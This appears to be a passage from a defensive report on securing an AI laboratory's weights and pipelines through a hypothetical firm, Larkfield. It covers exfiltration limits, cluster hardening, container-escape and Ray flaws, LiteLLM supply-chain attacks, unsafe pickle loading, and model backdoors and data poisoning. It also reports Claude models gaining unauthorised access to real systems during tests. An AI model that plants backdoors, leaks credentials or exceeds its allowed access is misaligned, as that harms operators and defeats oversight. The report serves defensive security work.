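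A follow-up method can check for exfiltration after every response while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below a set level. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that the method still missed some attacks carrying only a few hundredths of a bit per token, at least within 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a service producing a million tokens a second would take more than eight years to leak a terabyte, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in fewer than 10,000 tokens, or a few long answers. No practical bandwidth limit would prevent a leak that small, so it is better to use master keys that never leave the key-management service and credentials that work only from approved locations.

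### Setting Larkfield's limit

Larkfield has an advantage over the largest companies because its model is nearly as big as theirs but it has far fewer customers. Suppose its service produces 20,000 tokens a second at its busiest, which needs 0.32 megabits per second. If outbound traffic were limited to 0.5 megabits per second, its 800 gigabytes of weights would take 148 days to leave, or about 15 days if a thief compressed them to a tenth of their size. The security team therefore plans on having two weeks to notice a theft. It sets an alert for any day when outbound traffic is much higher than the number of answers would explain.

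Research clusters serve no customers, so their limit on outbound data can be lower still. Researchers need to send out charts and test results, but these are small. Programs that produce large outputs, such as synthetic training data, can run inside the protected zone and store their results there.

Under the same limit, Larkfield would need five months to send its own model's weights to a second cloud provider. An approved copy therefore needs a separate, faster route, which opens for one destination, carries no more data than the approved file contains, and then closes. A dishonest insider would most want to use this route, so Larkfield requires two approvers for it and has the security team compare the file's hash at both ends.

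## Hardening the training and serving clusters

Access rules and traffic limits work only while the organisation controls the machines that apply them. An intruder who takes over one of Larkfield's machines can use the identity of every job on it and copy any weights in its memory. An intruder who takes over the control plane could do this on every machine. Hardening a cluster means changing its settings so that one bad job or stolen account is not enough to take over a machine or the control plane.

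Kubernetes leaves many protective settings off by default because some programs would not run with them on. Kubernetes guides cover ordinary services well but give little detail on the accelerators, fast networks and shared file systems of a training cluster. Guidance for supercomputers often suits these components better. NIST published a guide to supercomputer security in February 2024 and completed its overlay for such systems in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

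### Who can give the cluster orders

Every command to a Kubernetes cluster goes through its API server, so Larkfield starts there. It removes the server's public internet address, and staff connect through a virtual private network (VPN) after signing in with a security key. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2024, with a VPN and a Microsoft identity service that checks risk at sign-in and detects unusual logins.

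Once someone has signed in, role-based access control (RBAC) determines what they can do. A role lists actions, such as create or delete, and the kinds of object they apply to, such as jobs or stored passwords. A binding gives that role to a person or program, usually within one namespace. Larkfield's researchers can create jobs and read logs in their own team's namespace. They cannot change roles, read stored secrets, or open a command line inside a pod that serves customers.

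Anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can run it under any service account there and load any secret stored there, even without permission to read secrets directly. Larkfield reserves the evaluation identity for reviewed code by giving evaluation jobs their own namespace, where only a submission program can create jobs. A researcher gives the program a code version, a checkpoint and a number of GPUs, and the program writes the full job specification. Researchers can no longer log into a running evaluation to see why it failed, so they first debug with a small model in their own namespace.

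The submission program also restores the separation between researchers' and administrators' access that is standard in supercomputing centres. In Kubernetes, both groups normally send their requests to the same API server. NIST's 2025 draft of the overlay recommends that administrators reach the management zone by a separate route from ordinary users. It also recommends that administrators run their own experiments from an ordinary account, so that a mistake in an experiment is not made with administrator privileges over the whole cluster.

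### Rules for what may start

RBAC controls who may create a pod, while admission rules control how much power the pod has over its machine. The API server applies these rules after checking the sender's permission and before recording the request.

The most important rule rejects privileged containers, which have almost as much control over a machine as its administrator. Code in a privileged container can read other jobs' memory and copy their credentials. The damage can spread because machines in a supercomputer often trust one another. NIST's 2024 guide warns that, in some configurations, anyone with administrator rights on one machine has them on all the others.

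Kubernetes comes with three security profiles for pods. "Privileged" allows everything, "Baseline" blocks the best-known ways for a pod to take over its machine, and "Restricted" also requires programs to run as ordinary users without special rights. A cluster can enforce a profile or just warn about violations. Larkfield starts with warnings. Suppose 140 of its 900 weekly jobs break the Restricted profile, and 125 of those use one old template that someone marked as privileged to get a GPU working. Correcting the template leaves 15 jobs to examine individually.

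A few jobs need extra rights. NVIDIA's profiling tools, which show why a program runs slowly, normally need administrator rights to read the GPU's performance counters. Larkfield sets aside four machines for profiling and keeps its real weights off them. OpenAI used admission rules to control container privileges and network access.

Google's advice on when to introduce these rules is questionable. *Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026) is a three-phase blueprint for GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service. The first phase includes Model Armor, a Google product that inspects prompts and responses, and nodes with encrypted memory. General admission rules come in the third. Both authors work for Google, and most of the steps involve a Google product. The built-in profiles cost nothing and block some of the easiest ways to take over a machine, so a laboratory should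 turn them on in the first phase.

### How far apart to keep workloads

An organisation can separate workloads by namespace, by node pool (a group of machines reserved for certain jobs) or by cluster.

| Boundary | What it separates | What the workloads still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Permissions, secrets and network rules | Machines, their operating-system kernels and the control plane | Very little |
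| Node pool | Machines, including their memory and accelerators | The control plane, and often the fast network and file systems | Idle machines when one pool is busy and another is not |
| Cluster | The control plane as well | The cloud account, and any service that both clusters use | More idle machines, and two systems to maintain |

Namespaces are enough to prevent accidents between colleagues but are a weak defence against an attacker, because a flaw in the shared kernel can give one container control of its neighbours. OpenAI ran some higher-risk tasks in gVisor, a container runtime that puts an extra layer between the program and the kernel.

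Larkfield considers a separate cluster for serving customers, since that workload takes requests from the internet. Research jobs use about 60 of the serving GPUs for 12 hours every night. Replacing that capacity would cost 60 GPUs × 12 hours × $2 = $1,440 a night, or about $526,000 a year, while the whole SL3 programme costs $750,000. Larkfield therefore keeps one cluster with separate node pools for serving, training, evaluation and notebooks. Sixty GPUs move from the serving pool to the training pool each evening and return in the morning. The pools still share a control plane, which makes protecting the API server more important.

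Machines that change pools can carry data with them. NIST recommends resetting GPUs between jobs, restarting the operating system, and checking firmware and critical files for changes. Under a specific control in the draft overlay, operators should clear a user's data from an accelerator before the next user gets it. If each move takes ten minutes, moving 60 GPUs twice a day costs $40 a day. Clearing every GPU after every short job would cost far more, so Larkfield does it only when a machine changes pools or has held weights.

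### Blocking outbound traffic by default

By default, pods in a Kubernetes cluster can all contact one another, and most can also reach the internet. Network policies can restrict both kinds of traffic, but CNCF points out that Kubernetes relies on a network plugin to enforce them. Without a suitable plugin, Kubernetes accepts a policy but does not enforce it. Larkfield therefore tests each policy from inside a pod by trying to reach an address that the policy should block.

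Two controls block outbound traffic. A network policy in each namespace denies all connections except those on an allowlist. The machines also have no public addresses, and the cloud provider's firewall applies a second allowlist. An intruder who takes over a machine can switch off the network policy, which runs on that machine, but not the firewall.

The allowlist should be short, and private links help keep it short. A private link reaches a service through the cloud provider's network without crossing the internet. OpenAI used such links extensively, including for the storage that held its research weights. If a private link to a storage service reaches every customer's storage, a thief could open an account with the same provider and copy the weights there, so Larkfield limits its link to its own storage accounts. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* recommends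 VPC Service Controls for this purpose and claims that attackers cannot take data outside its perimeter even with stolen credentials. Google Cloud sells the product, and the claim depends on the customer having drawn the perimeter correctly.

DNS lookups need a limit too, because a program can hide data in the names it queries. Larkfield's pods can query only an internal DNS server, which resolves only names on the allowlist.

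Researchers notice this change most because they can no longer install packages or download public datasets directly from a training job. Larkfield therefore provides an internal copy of approved packages. Researchers who need access to a new destination get a decision within one working day. Each approval expires after 90 days because the list would otherwise keep growing until it allowed almost anything through.

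A block on internet access can also fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfigured test environment at another company had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

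### Services, machine images and logs

Network rules limit which programs can connect, but a compromised program may be running at a permitted address. Services can guard against this by checking each other's certificates, issued by the company's internal authority, before they exchange data. At Larkfield, the service that hands out checkpoints rejects any program without the right certificate. The main drawback is that an expired certificate can stop a service, so software has to renew certificates automatically.

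CNCF notes that many serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, come with a web server that does not encrypt traffic. Larkfield places an encrypted gateway in front of its serving programs. A second CNCF article adds that Kubernetes can isolate a pod but cannot determine whether the model inside should answer a prompt or use a tool. Those checks should also run in front of the model.

Encrypting everything is harder on a training cluster, where accelerators exchange data constantly. NIST's draft overlay says that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet, and suggests using private networks with no route to the outside instead. Larkfield encrypts traffic to its scheduler, key service and checkpoint service, but leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted on a separate network.

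Every machine starts from a standard image. Larkfield's image fixes the versions of the operating system, the GPU driver and the software that connects containers to GPUs, and it has remote login turned off. Engineers change the image and replace the machines, and never repair one by hand. NIST's draft notes that if machines are identical, scanning one for vulnerabilities may be enough.

Patching means replacing the machines, which interrupts training. NIST recognises that long jobs can outlast an organisation's normal patching deadline and need special handling. The interruption may still be cheap. If Larkfield waits for a checkpoint and then spends two hours replacing machines and restarting, even interrupting a job on all 2,000 GPUs costs 2,000 GPUs × 2 hours × $2 = $8,000, less than 0.1% of the $8.6 million training cost. Larkfield therefore installs critical fixes within three days and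 saves the rest for a monthly pause.

For logging, NIST's draft gives the management zone the highest priority, followed by the access zone, with storage and computing last. This suits a scientific centre whose machines would otherwise produce more records than anyone could use. An AI laboratory should give storage a higher priority, since every read of the weights happens there. Larkfield logs all of these reads and every request to the API server. On the training machines, a small program records only unusual events, such as a new driver loading or a process gaining administrator rights, and immediately sends them off the machine in case it disappears. Google Cloud advises against logging customers' prompts and answers unless a policy explicitly permits it, because the log would become another store of sensitive data.

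### The privileged software behind every GPU job

A container cannot normally use the host machine's GPU. A program on the host has to attach the device and the driver's files as the container starts, which takes administrator rights. On machines with NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually does this. The toolkit handles containers that may be hostile, so a flaw in it can break the isolation between them and the host.

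Several such mistakes came to light within a year. ZeroPath, a security company, lists a 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-0132, as a race condition in which an attacker can change something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. In February 2025, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) reported another flaw of this class, CVE-2025-23359, in the toolkit's default configuration.

The most serious case followed in July 2025. The security company Wiz found that a malicious container could gain full control of its host through a flaw in how the toolkit prepares containers. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes an escape that takes only three lines. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, is an "untrusted search path", which means that a privileged program loads code from a location that an unprivileged user can influence. It scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News (2025). Briefly's *Critical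 NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services*, a news summary, reports that it affected 37% of cloud environments.

That percentage measures how widespread the flaw was, not how many attackers used it. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266*, an entry from the US agency CISA dated 18 July 2025 records no exploitation. An update fixed the flaw, and an advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists version 1.17.8 of the toolkit as the first safe one.

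Admission rules would not have stopped this attack, because the toolkit held the dangerous privilege, not the container. The damage such a flaw can do depends on which containers share a machine. If Larkfield's notebooks ran on the same machines as its evaluation jobs, one malicious package in a notebook could have given an intruder access to the weights. With separate node pools, the intruder would control a machine that holds no weights. Separate pools give little protection if the malicious code is in the evaluation container itself, so Larkfield also has to check what goes into its containers.

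Confidential computing, which protects against the host machine's owner, does little against this class of flaw. Google recommends it in its blueprint but acknowledges that it does not protect against application flaws or authorised users with access to the machine. Larkfield is at greater risk from insiders and stolen accounts than from its provider, so it leaves confidential computing for later.

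### Fast networks and shared file systems

Kubernetes network policies usually filter packets in the operating-system kernel, but InfiniBand transfers bypass the kernel. A policy can therefore block all ordinary traffic between two machines and leave the InfiniBand connection open.

InfiniBand separates machines using its own partitions, and a machine can communicate only with others in the same partition. Larkfield asks its cloud provider to put training and evaluation in different partitions and to enforce them in the network's switches, where an intruder on a machine cannot change them. Larkfield gives a job access to InfiniBand only if the job runs on several machines. The program that assigns partitions needs the same protection as the Kubernetes control plane. Researchers lose some flexibility because a training job cannot borrow evaluation machines until someone changes the partition.

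Partitions are less reassuring when different companies share a network. Oracle, which rents out InfiniBand clusters, says the technology was not designed for hostile tenants and is notoriously difficult to secure when tenants have administrator rights on their machines. Oracle sells a solution, but the admission is credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest. Larkfield should ask its provider who else uses its network and what separates them.

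NIST's strongest recommendation here is to use several physical networks. One carries the fast traffic, and another connects users to the machines. A third, the management network, connects to a small controller inside each machine that can restart it or install a new operating system, regardless of what software is running. Anyone who reaches that controller can bypass every Kubernetes setting. The provider runs the management network in a rented cluster, but a laboratory that builds its own data centre has to protect that network itself.

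Shared file systems have a similar weakness. Many training clusters use one to give thousands of machines quick access to the same data. According to NIST, the machines that connect to such a file system usually enforce its permissions themselves. A rogue machine that connects can therefore read or change everything, whatever the permissions on each file. Using different encryption keys for different users or groups can keep their data separate, which encrypting the file system as a whole does not do.

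For this reason, Larkfield keeps weights in object storage, which checks the credential on each request instead of trusting the machine that sends it. It uses the shared file system for training data and temporary files, and connects each pool only to the folders it needs. Loading weights from object storage can be slower, so evaluation jobs may keep a temporary copy on their own machine until they finish.

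### Notebooks and Ray

A notebook server runs whatever code its user types, so anyone who can reach an unprotected one can run code on it. Notebooks also tend to stay open for weeks with old credentials in memory. Larkfield puts them behind the company's sign-in page, runs them on machines without access to the weights, and shuts down any notebook that has been idle for eight hours.

Shutting down an idle notebook can destroy work that exists only in its memory. NIST's draft distinguishes a user's login session from the programs it started, so the system can end an idle session and let the programs continue. At Larkfield, anything that takes more than an hour has to run as a separate job, which continues after the notebook closes.

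Ray presents a bigger problem. AI teams use this open-source framework to spread Python programs over many machines for training, reinforcement learning and serving. It is designed to run code on request. Ray's documentation states that a cluster needs a safe network and trusted code, and that security must come from outside the cluster. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that the open-source version did not authenticate users of its dashboard or programming interface until November 2025. Before then, anyone who could reach the dashboard could operate the cluster.

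Many people put Ray on the open internet anyway. Attackers exploited this between September 2023 and March 2024, in a campaign the security company Oligo named ShadowRay. The weakness has a severity score of 9.8, but BeyondMachines reports that it remained unpatched because Ray's design assumes a trusted network. Ray's developers disagreed with users who had exposed the open interface and considered it a flaw rather than intended behaviour.

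In a second campaign in November 2025, attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters they hijacked, stole data and credentials, and launched attacks on other websites. Oligo Security found that they used Ray's own scheduling features to spread from one exposed cluster to the next. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and within five days they had moved to GitHub. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes the researchers' count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. The attackers probably took over far fewer servers than were exposed.

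Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication, which requires every request to the control services to contain an access token. Ray's *Token Authentication* lists the feature as off by default, and GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) says the vendor plans to turn it on by default in a later release. Ray's instructions explain that a cluster uses the same token for its lifetime, that tokens do not expire, and that Ray stores them unencrypted by default. Even with the feature on, a former employee's copy of the token would still work, and the logs could not be used to tell users apart. From version 2.55, Ray can instead use Kubernetes RBAC, which gives each user separate permissions.

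Larkfield creates a new Ray cluster for each job and deletes it afterwards. It turns on RBAC and uses a network policy that lets only the job's own pods connect. The network policy matters more, because it would have kept out the attackers of 2023 even without token authentication. Red Hat's commercial platform applies similar isolation by default, which is safer than expecting each researcher to remember it.

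### One job specification before and after

Larkfield's most common evaluation job loads a checkpoint onto one machine and tests it on 5,000 engineering drawings. A researcher wrote the original specification two years ago, and colleagues have copied it ever since. The table compares that specification with the one the submission program now generates.

| Line | Before | After | Effect of the change |
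|---|---|---|---|
| `namespace` | `default` | `evaluation` | The job falls under stricter rules and cannot load other teams' secrets. |
| `serviceAccountName` | `research-shared` | `eval-reader` | The job can read one checkpoint instead of all of them. |
| `automountServiceAccountToken` | Absent, so on | `false` | The job gets no token for the Kubernetes API. It still gets one for the cloud's identity service. |
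| `image` | `eval:latest` | `eval@sha256:…` | The job runs one exact container, identified by its hash. |
| `privileged` | `true` | `false` | Code in the job no longer has control of the machine. |
| `runAsNonRoot` | Absent | `true` | The program runs as an ordinary user. |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation` | Absent, so allowed | `false` | The program cannot gain more rights after it starts. |
| `capabilities` | Absent, so a default set | `drop: ["ALL"]` | The program loses special rights that it never used. |
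| `seccompProfile` | Absent | `RuntimeDefault` | The kernel rejects unusual requests that attacks often depend on. |
| `hostNetwork` | `true` | `false` | The pod gets its own network address, so network policies apply to it. |
| `hostIPC` | `true` | `false` | The job can no longer reach memory that the machine's other programs share. A private memory volume replaces it. |
| `volumes` | The whole shared file system | Test drawings (read-only) and one results folder | The job cannot read or damage other projects' data. |
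| `env` | A cloud key in plain text | No key | Nobody can steal the key from the file. |
| `nodeSelector` | Absent | `pool: evaluation` | The job does not share a machine with notebooks. |
| `activeDeadlineSeconds` | Absent | `14400` | A job that hangs stops after four hours. |
| `nvidia.com/gpu` | `8` | `8` | No change. |

The Restricted profile would reject the old version because of eight of these lines, from `privileged` to `volumes` (excluding any the researcher had already corrected). It would miss the other seven changes. Larkfield adds its own admission rules for most of those, and a scanner checks each specification for keys before anyone can save it to the code repository.

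Most of the old settings were there for a reason. The researcher had used `hostIPC` because the program's processes exchange large amounts of data through shared memory, and a container gets only a little by default. Forbidding the setting without a replacement would have broken the job and led the researcher to seek an exception. The private memory volume safely gives the program the shared memory it needs.

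A training job on several machines also needs the right to lock its memory in place, which Kubernetes calls `IPC_LOCK`, because InfiniBand cards write directly into that memory. Neither Baseline nor Restricted allows a job to add this right, so Larkfield makes an exception for it in the training namespace and keeps every other rule. Without this exception, someone would probably mark the whole job as privileged again.

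### Hardening a laboratory that is already running

Larkfield can correct one template in an afternoon, but Anthropic's experience is a better guide to the work in a large organisation. Its security team began the company-wide effort of April 2026 because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a large scale, and engineers kept adding infrastructure.

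Two of the six results that Anthropic lists are the reduction in standing access and the identity checks between internal services. The other four are:

- computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- the removal of old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services
- tighter isolation around workloads
- more monitoring of the machines themselves, so that unexpected behaviour shows up as it happens.

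In June 2024, OpenAI described default blocking in its research environment. Anthropic's list suggests that at least some of its clusters still lacked it almost two years later, although the company already used bandwidth limits to protect its weights. Settings that take a few lines to add to a new cluster are much harder to apply to one where thousands of jobs depend on the old behaviour.

Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic compiled the list of changes itself and has not published the criteria or the number of exceptions, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the changes are.

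Anthropic also says the effort missed evaluations, especially those that other companies ran. The July incidents took place in an outside company's test environment, where Anthropic's new cluster settings did not apply.

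## Checking the code, packages, data and model files that enter the pipeline

A malicious package in an evaluation job's container can read the weights even on a hardened cluster, because Larkfield's own staff start the job. Other inputs do harm more slowly, by changing what the model learns.

### What enters a training run

Larkfield traces one training run back to its inputs. The run's container combines a supplier's base image, about 300 open-source packages and Larkfield's own code. The training data consists of web text, licensed drawings and drawings from customers. The run starts from one of Larkfield's own checkpoints or from a model that another organisation published.

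| Input | What Larkfield can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source package | The file is identical to the one it approved | Whether that version was harmless |
| Container image | Who signed it, and which reported vulnerabilities it contains | Vulnerabilities that nobody has reported |
| Public dataset | Nobody has changed it since Larkfield recorded its hash | Whether someone planted examples before then |
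| Customers' drawings | Which account uploaded them, and when | What the customer intended |
| Downloaded model | The publisher signed these exact files | How the publisher trained it, and any hidden behaviour |
| Merged code | Who wrote it and who approved it | Whether the reviewer understood it |
| Configuration | The running cluster matches the approved files | Whether the approved settings are safe |
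| Checkpoint | Which job wrote it, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether that job trained on poisoned data |

Software can check a file's origin and history exactly, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check what the file will do when it runs or what a model will learn from it.

### A compromised package

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM depended on. The attackers had already compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a token for publishing LiteLLM.

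The malware ran during installation. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, it stole cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets, API keys, server login keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The first user reported it after one hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI withdrew the infected version after two hours and 32 minutes. By then programmers and automated systems had downloaded that version more than 119,000 times. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 258,000 times over the same period, so nearly half of all installations took the newest version without anyone choosing it.

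The effects of the attack lasted much longer than the exposure. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in it and linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

A lock file or a cooldown, both simple controls, would have protected a user. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer refuses anything else. The output of the `pip freeze` command is not a lock file because it records only versions. A cooldown makes the installer ignore packages newer than, say, three days, which is nearly 30 times as long as the malicious LiteLLM was available.

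A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner that identifies them. If everyone waited three days, security researchers could still find malware because they regularly scan new packages, but PyPI would lose early reports from users, who sent it 13 during the LiteLLM attack. A laboratory with valuable weights should still wait while others install new releases.

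Larkfield applies both controls to its internal copy of approved packages. An engineer can admit a security fix on the day of its release after reading the changes. The engineer compares the distributed package with the previous distributed package, because in March LiteLLM's distributed package did not match its source code.

Larkfield also removes packages it does not need. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package, which ran malware when a program imported it. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install that package.

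### Controls on the build pipeline

A build pipeline, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), tests code after each change, builds it and releases it. To do this, it holds keys that can publish packages or change a cluster. Anyone who can run code in the pipeline may be able to steal those keys, so the first control restricts who can start the pipeline.

GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, normally tests a stranger's proposed change without giving it the project's secrets. A trigger called `pull_request_target` gives workflows access to those secrets for tasks such as labelling proposals. If such a workflow runs the stranger's code, the stranger can steal the secrets. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that an attacker compromised Trivy by abusing a workflow with this trigger.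 PyPI advises projects to avoid the trigger and warns that attackers have also hidden commands in the titles of proposed changes.

In its 2024 architecture, OpenAI restricted who could create, open or trigger its infrastructure pipelines, to protect the secrets inside them. It also restricted access to the workers, the machines that run the builds.

Even when access to workers is restricted, a malicious build can leave behind an altered compiler or package that affects later builds on the same worker. Larkfield therefore creates a new virtual machine for each build and deletes it afterwards. It keeps the key that signs finished software in a separate service, because a build that could read the key could sign anything.

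OpenAI requires more than one person to approve code before deployment, which guards against a single dishonest or careless engineer. Larkfield already requires a second person to approve changes to its training code. It requires two reviewers besides the author for the pipeline's own files, since anyone who can change those files can remove the other checks. An approval applies to one exact version, and any later edit cancels it. Coding agents can propose changes but cannot approve them.

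The last control is to keep the infrastructure's configuration in files that are reviewed like other code. Larkfield checks each change automatically, as OpenAI did, and also runs a program that compares the cluster with the files every five minutes and reverses any difference. If an intruder opens a firewall port by hand, the program closes it and alerts the security team. The program does not protect against a malicious change that has passed review, and will keep reapplying it.

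### Signatures and provenance records

Someone who receives a finished file cannot tell whether the pipeline followed these rules. A digital signature provides partial evidence. The sender signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed.

A provenance record shows how a file was made, which a signature alone does not. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification, sets out what the record contains and how far to trust it. The build service generates and signs the record, which lists the hash of the output, the source repository and exact version, the build instructions and the service's identity. The recipient checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches the file, and compares the repository and build service with the expected ones.

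SLSA has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign that record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent a build's own instructions from accessing the signing key.

LiteLLM adopted several of these protections after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and signed container images. But LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a second malicious release on 21 October 2026.

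The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's own investigation. On 27 May someone put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used it to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and then obtained the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from an account tied to one device, but it had relaxed that rule the same week so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

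The malicious package was available for about 1 hour and 40 minutes and had roughly 49,000 downloads. It ran whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

Revoking the key at any time in the 136 days before the attacker used it would have prevented this attack. The approval rule failed because it accepted a stolen token as a person's approval. If every release had required each approver to touch a hardware security key, two tokens would not have been enough to approve one.

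A careful user might also have caught the October release. Help Net Security reports that build records for the container image gave its source as `Berri-AI/litellm`, while the real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`. The image would have passed a check for a valid signature alone, but a program that compared the exact repository name would have rejected it. The attacker also deleted the pipeline's logs, so LiteLLM lost some of the evidence. Larkfield sends its own pipeline logs to a separate account that no engineer on the pipeline can change.

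### One model from training to serving

A large model consists of many files, and someone who replaces one of them changes the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together. OpenSSF is a foundation for the security of open-source software. Larkfield uses the specification to sign a finished 800-gigabyte model, stored as 40 weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer (the file that defines how text becomes tokens).

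1. The training job writes the files. A separate signing service calculates the hash of each one and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The service signs the whole manifest and stores the result in a small file beside the model. The model files themselves stay the same.
3. The service adds a provenance record with the version of the training code, the container's hash, the datasets' hashes and the starting checkpoint.
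4. Another job converts the weights to a smaller number format for serving. This changes every weight file, so the job verifies the original first. The signing service then signs the new files and records which model they came from.
5. Each serving machine copies the new files to its own disk, recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. It also checks that the signer was Larkfield's release service and that the manifest's hash is the one in the approved configuration.
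6. The machine loads the copy it has just checked. If it loaded the files from shared storage instead, someone could replace them between the check and the loading.

The comparison with the approved configuration in step 5 stops an attacker from substituting an old model, whose signature is still valid. Checking the signer's identity is just as important, because anyone can sign a model with their own key. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM address as well as a valid signature.

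The calculation is cheap. If a processor core can hash two gigabytes a second, eight cores need 50 seconds for the full 800 gigabytes.

Larkfield still has to protect the signing key. Maruseac and colleagues designed the format to work with ordinary keys, company certificates or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, an open-source signing system. In keyless signing, a service confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore's public version records each signing in an open log, which could reveal that unreleased models exist, so Larkfield runs a private version. LiteLLM also replaced its stored image-signing key with keyless signing in November 2026. That removes one secret but would not have stopped October's attacker, who controlled the pipeline that requested the signatures.

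In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean explains that a model's signature, SLSA provenance record and list of components can all take the same form, a signed statement about the model's hash. Sharif objects, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that signing model files does not cover the training data's history or the model's later answers. Larkfield's provenance record identifies the training datasets but does not show where each document in them came from.

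### Files that run code when they load

It is important to verify a downloaded model before loading it, because loading some formats can run a program. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores a series of instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can call almost any function, including one that runs system commands. A malicious model file can therefore steal the job's credentials while it is being loaded.

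Attackers have used this method. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* cites a warning from F5 Labs that a model-sharing site's scans do not guarantee that a file is safe. Scanners usually look for known dangerous functions, so an attacker can try one that is not on the list.

A file in the safetensors format contains no instructions. It begins with a short description of each block of numbers (its name, type, shape and position), and the rest is the numbers. The loading program only has to copy them into memory. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, still uses Pickle for its checkpoints, but since version 2.6 it has allowed only a short list of operations by default when loading them. This restriction is useful but less reliable than a format with no instructions. In earlier versions, a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a file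 run code even when the user had turned the restriction on.

Even in a safer format, some models come with separate Python code for an unusual design, and the loading library runs that code if the user agrees. Larkfield forbids running it unless an engineer has reviewed it. If a model is available only as a Pickle file, Larkfield converts it to safetensors on a machine without credentials or network access, because converting the file requires loading it.

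### Behaviour that someone planted in a published model

Safetensors prevents a file from running code, but the model in the file can still have a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" models are an example. The security company ProjectDiscovery used only a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight (publicly downloadable) model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the trigger appeared while the altered model was running inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the model disclosed the project's credentials.

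In a second experiment reported by Help Net Security, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe attacked the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall facts. They planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

If the original developer had signed its files and the user had checked the signatures, the user would have detected both changes, because the altered weights would no longer match the signatures. Signing would not help if the developer had planted the backdoor or had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the developer would then sign the backdoored model and the check would succeed.

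Testing a model is a poor substitute for checking where it came from. Larkfield's evaluation uses 5,000 drawings, so it will miss any trigger that appears in none of them. In joint guidance on open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to establish a model's origin before they test it: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They also recommend recording a missing signature as an open risk.

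These experiments show that such backdoors take few resources to make, but they don't measure how many published models contain one. Larkfield still uses one downloaded model, which reads handwritten notes on drawings. Larkfield records that the model is unsigned and gives the job that runs it only the credentials to read its input folder.

### What screening of training data can find

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the weights, by adding examples to the training data. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Banerjee and Aarne, *AI Integrity*, 2026). The number stayed nearly constant as models and their datasets grew. The backdoor was a simple one that made the models produce nonsense, so subtler behaviour may need more examples.

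Such a small number of malicious documents is hard to find by sampling. Suppose Larkfield trains on 50 million documents, of which 250 are malicious. If staff read 10,000 at random, they have about a 5% chance of seeing even one malicious document. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 600,000, and they would still have to recognise the document as malicious.

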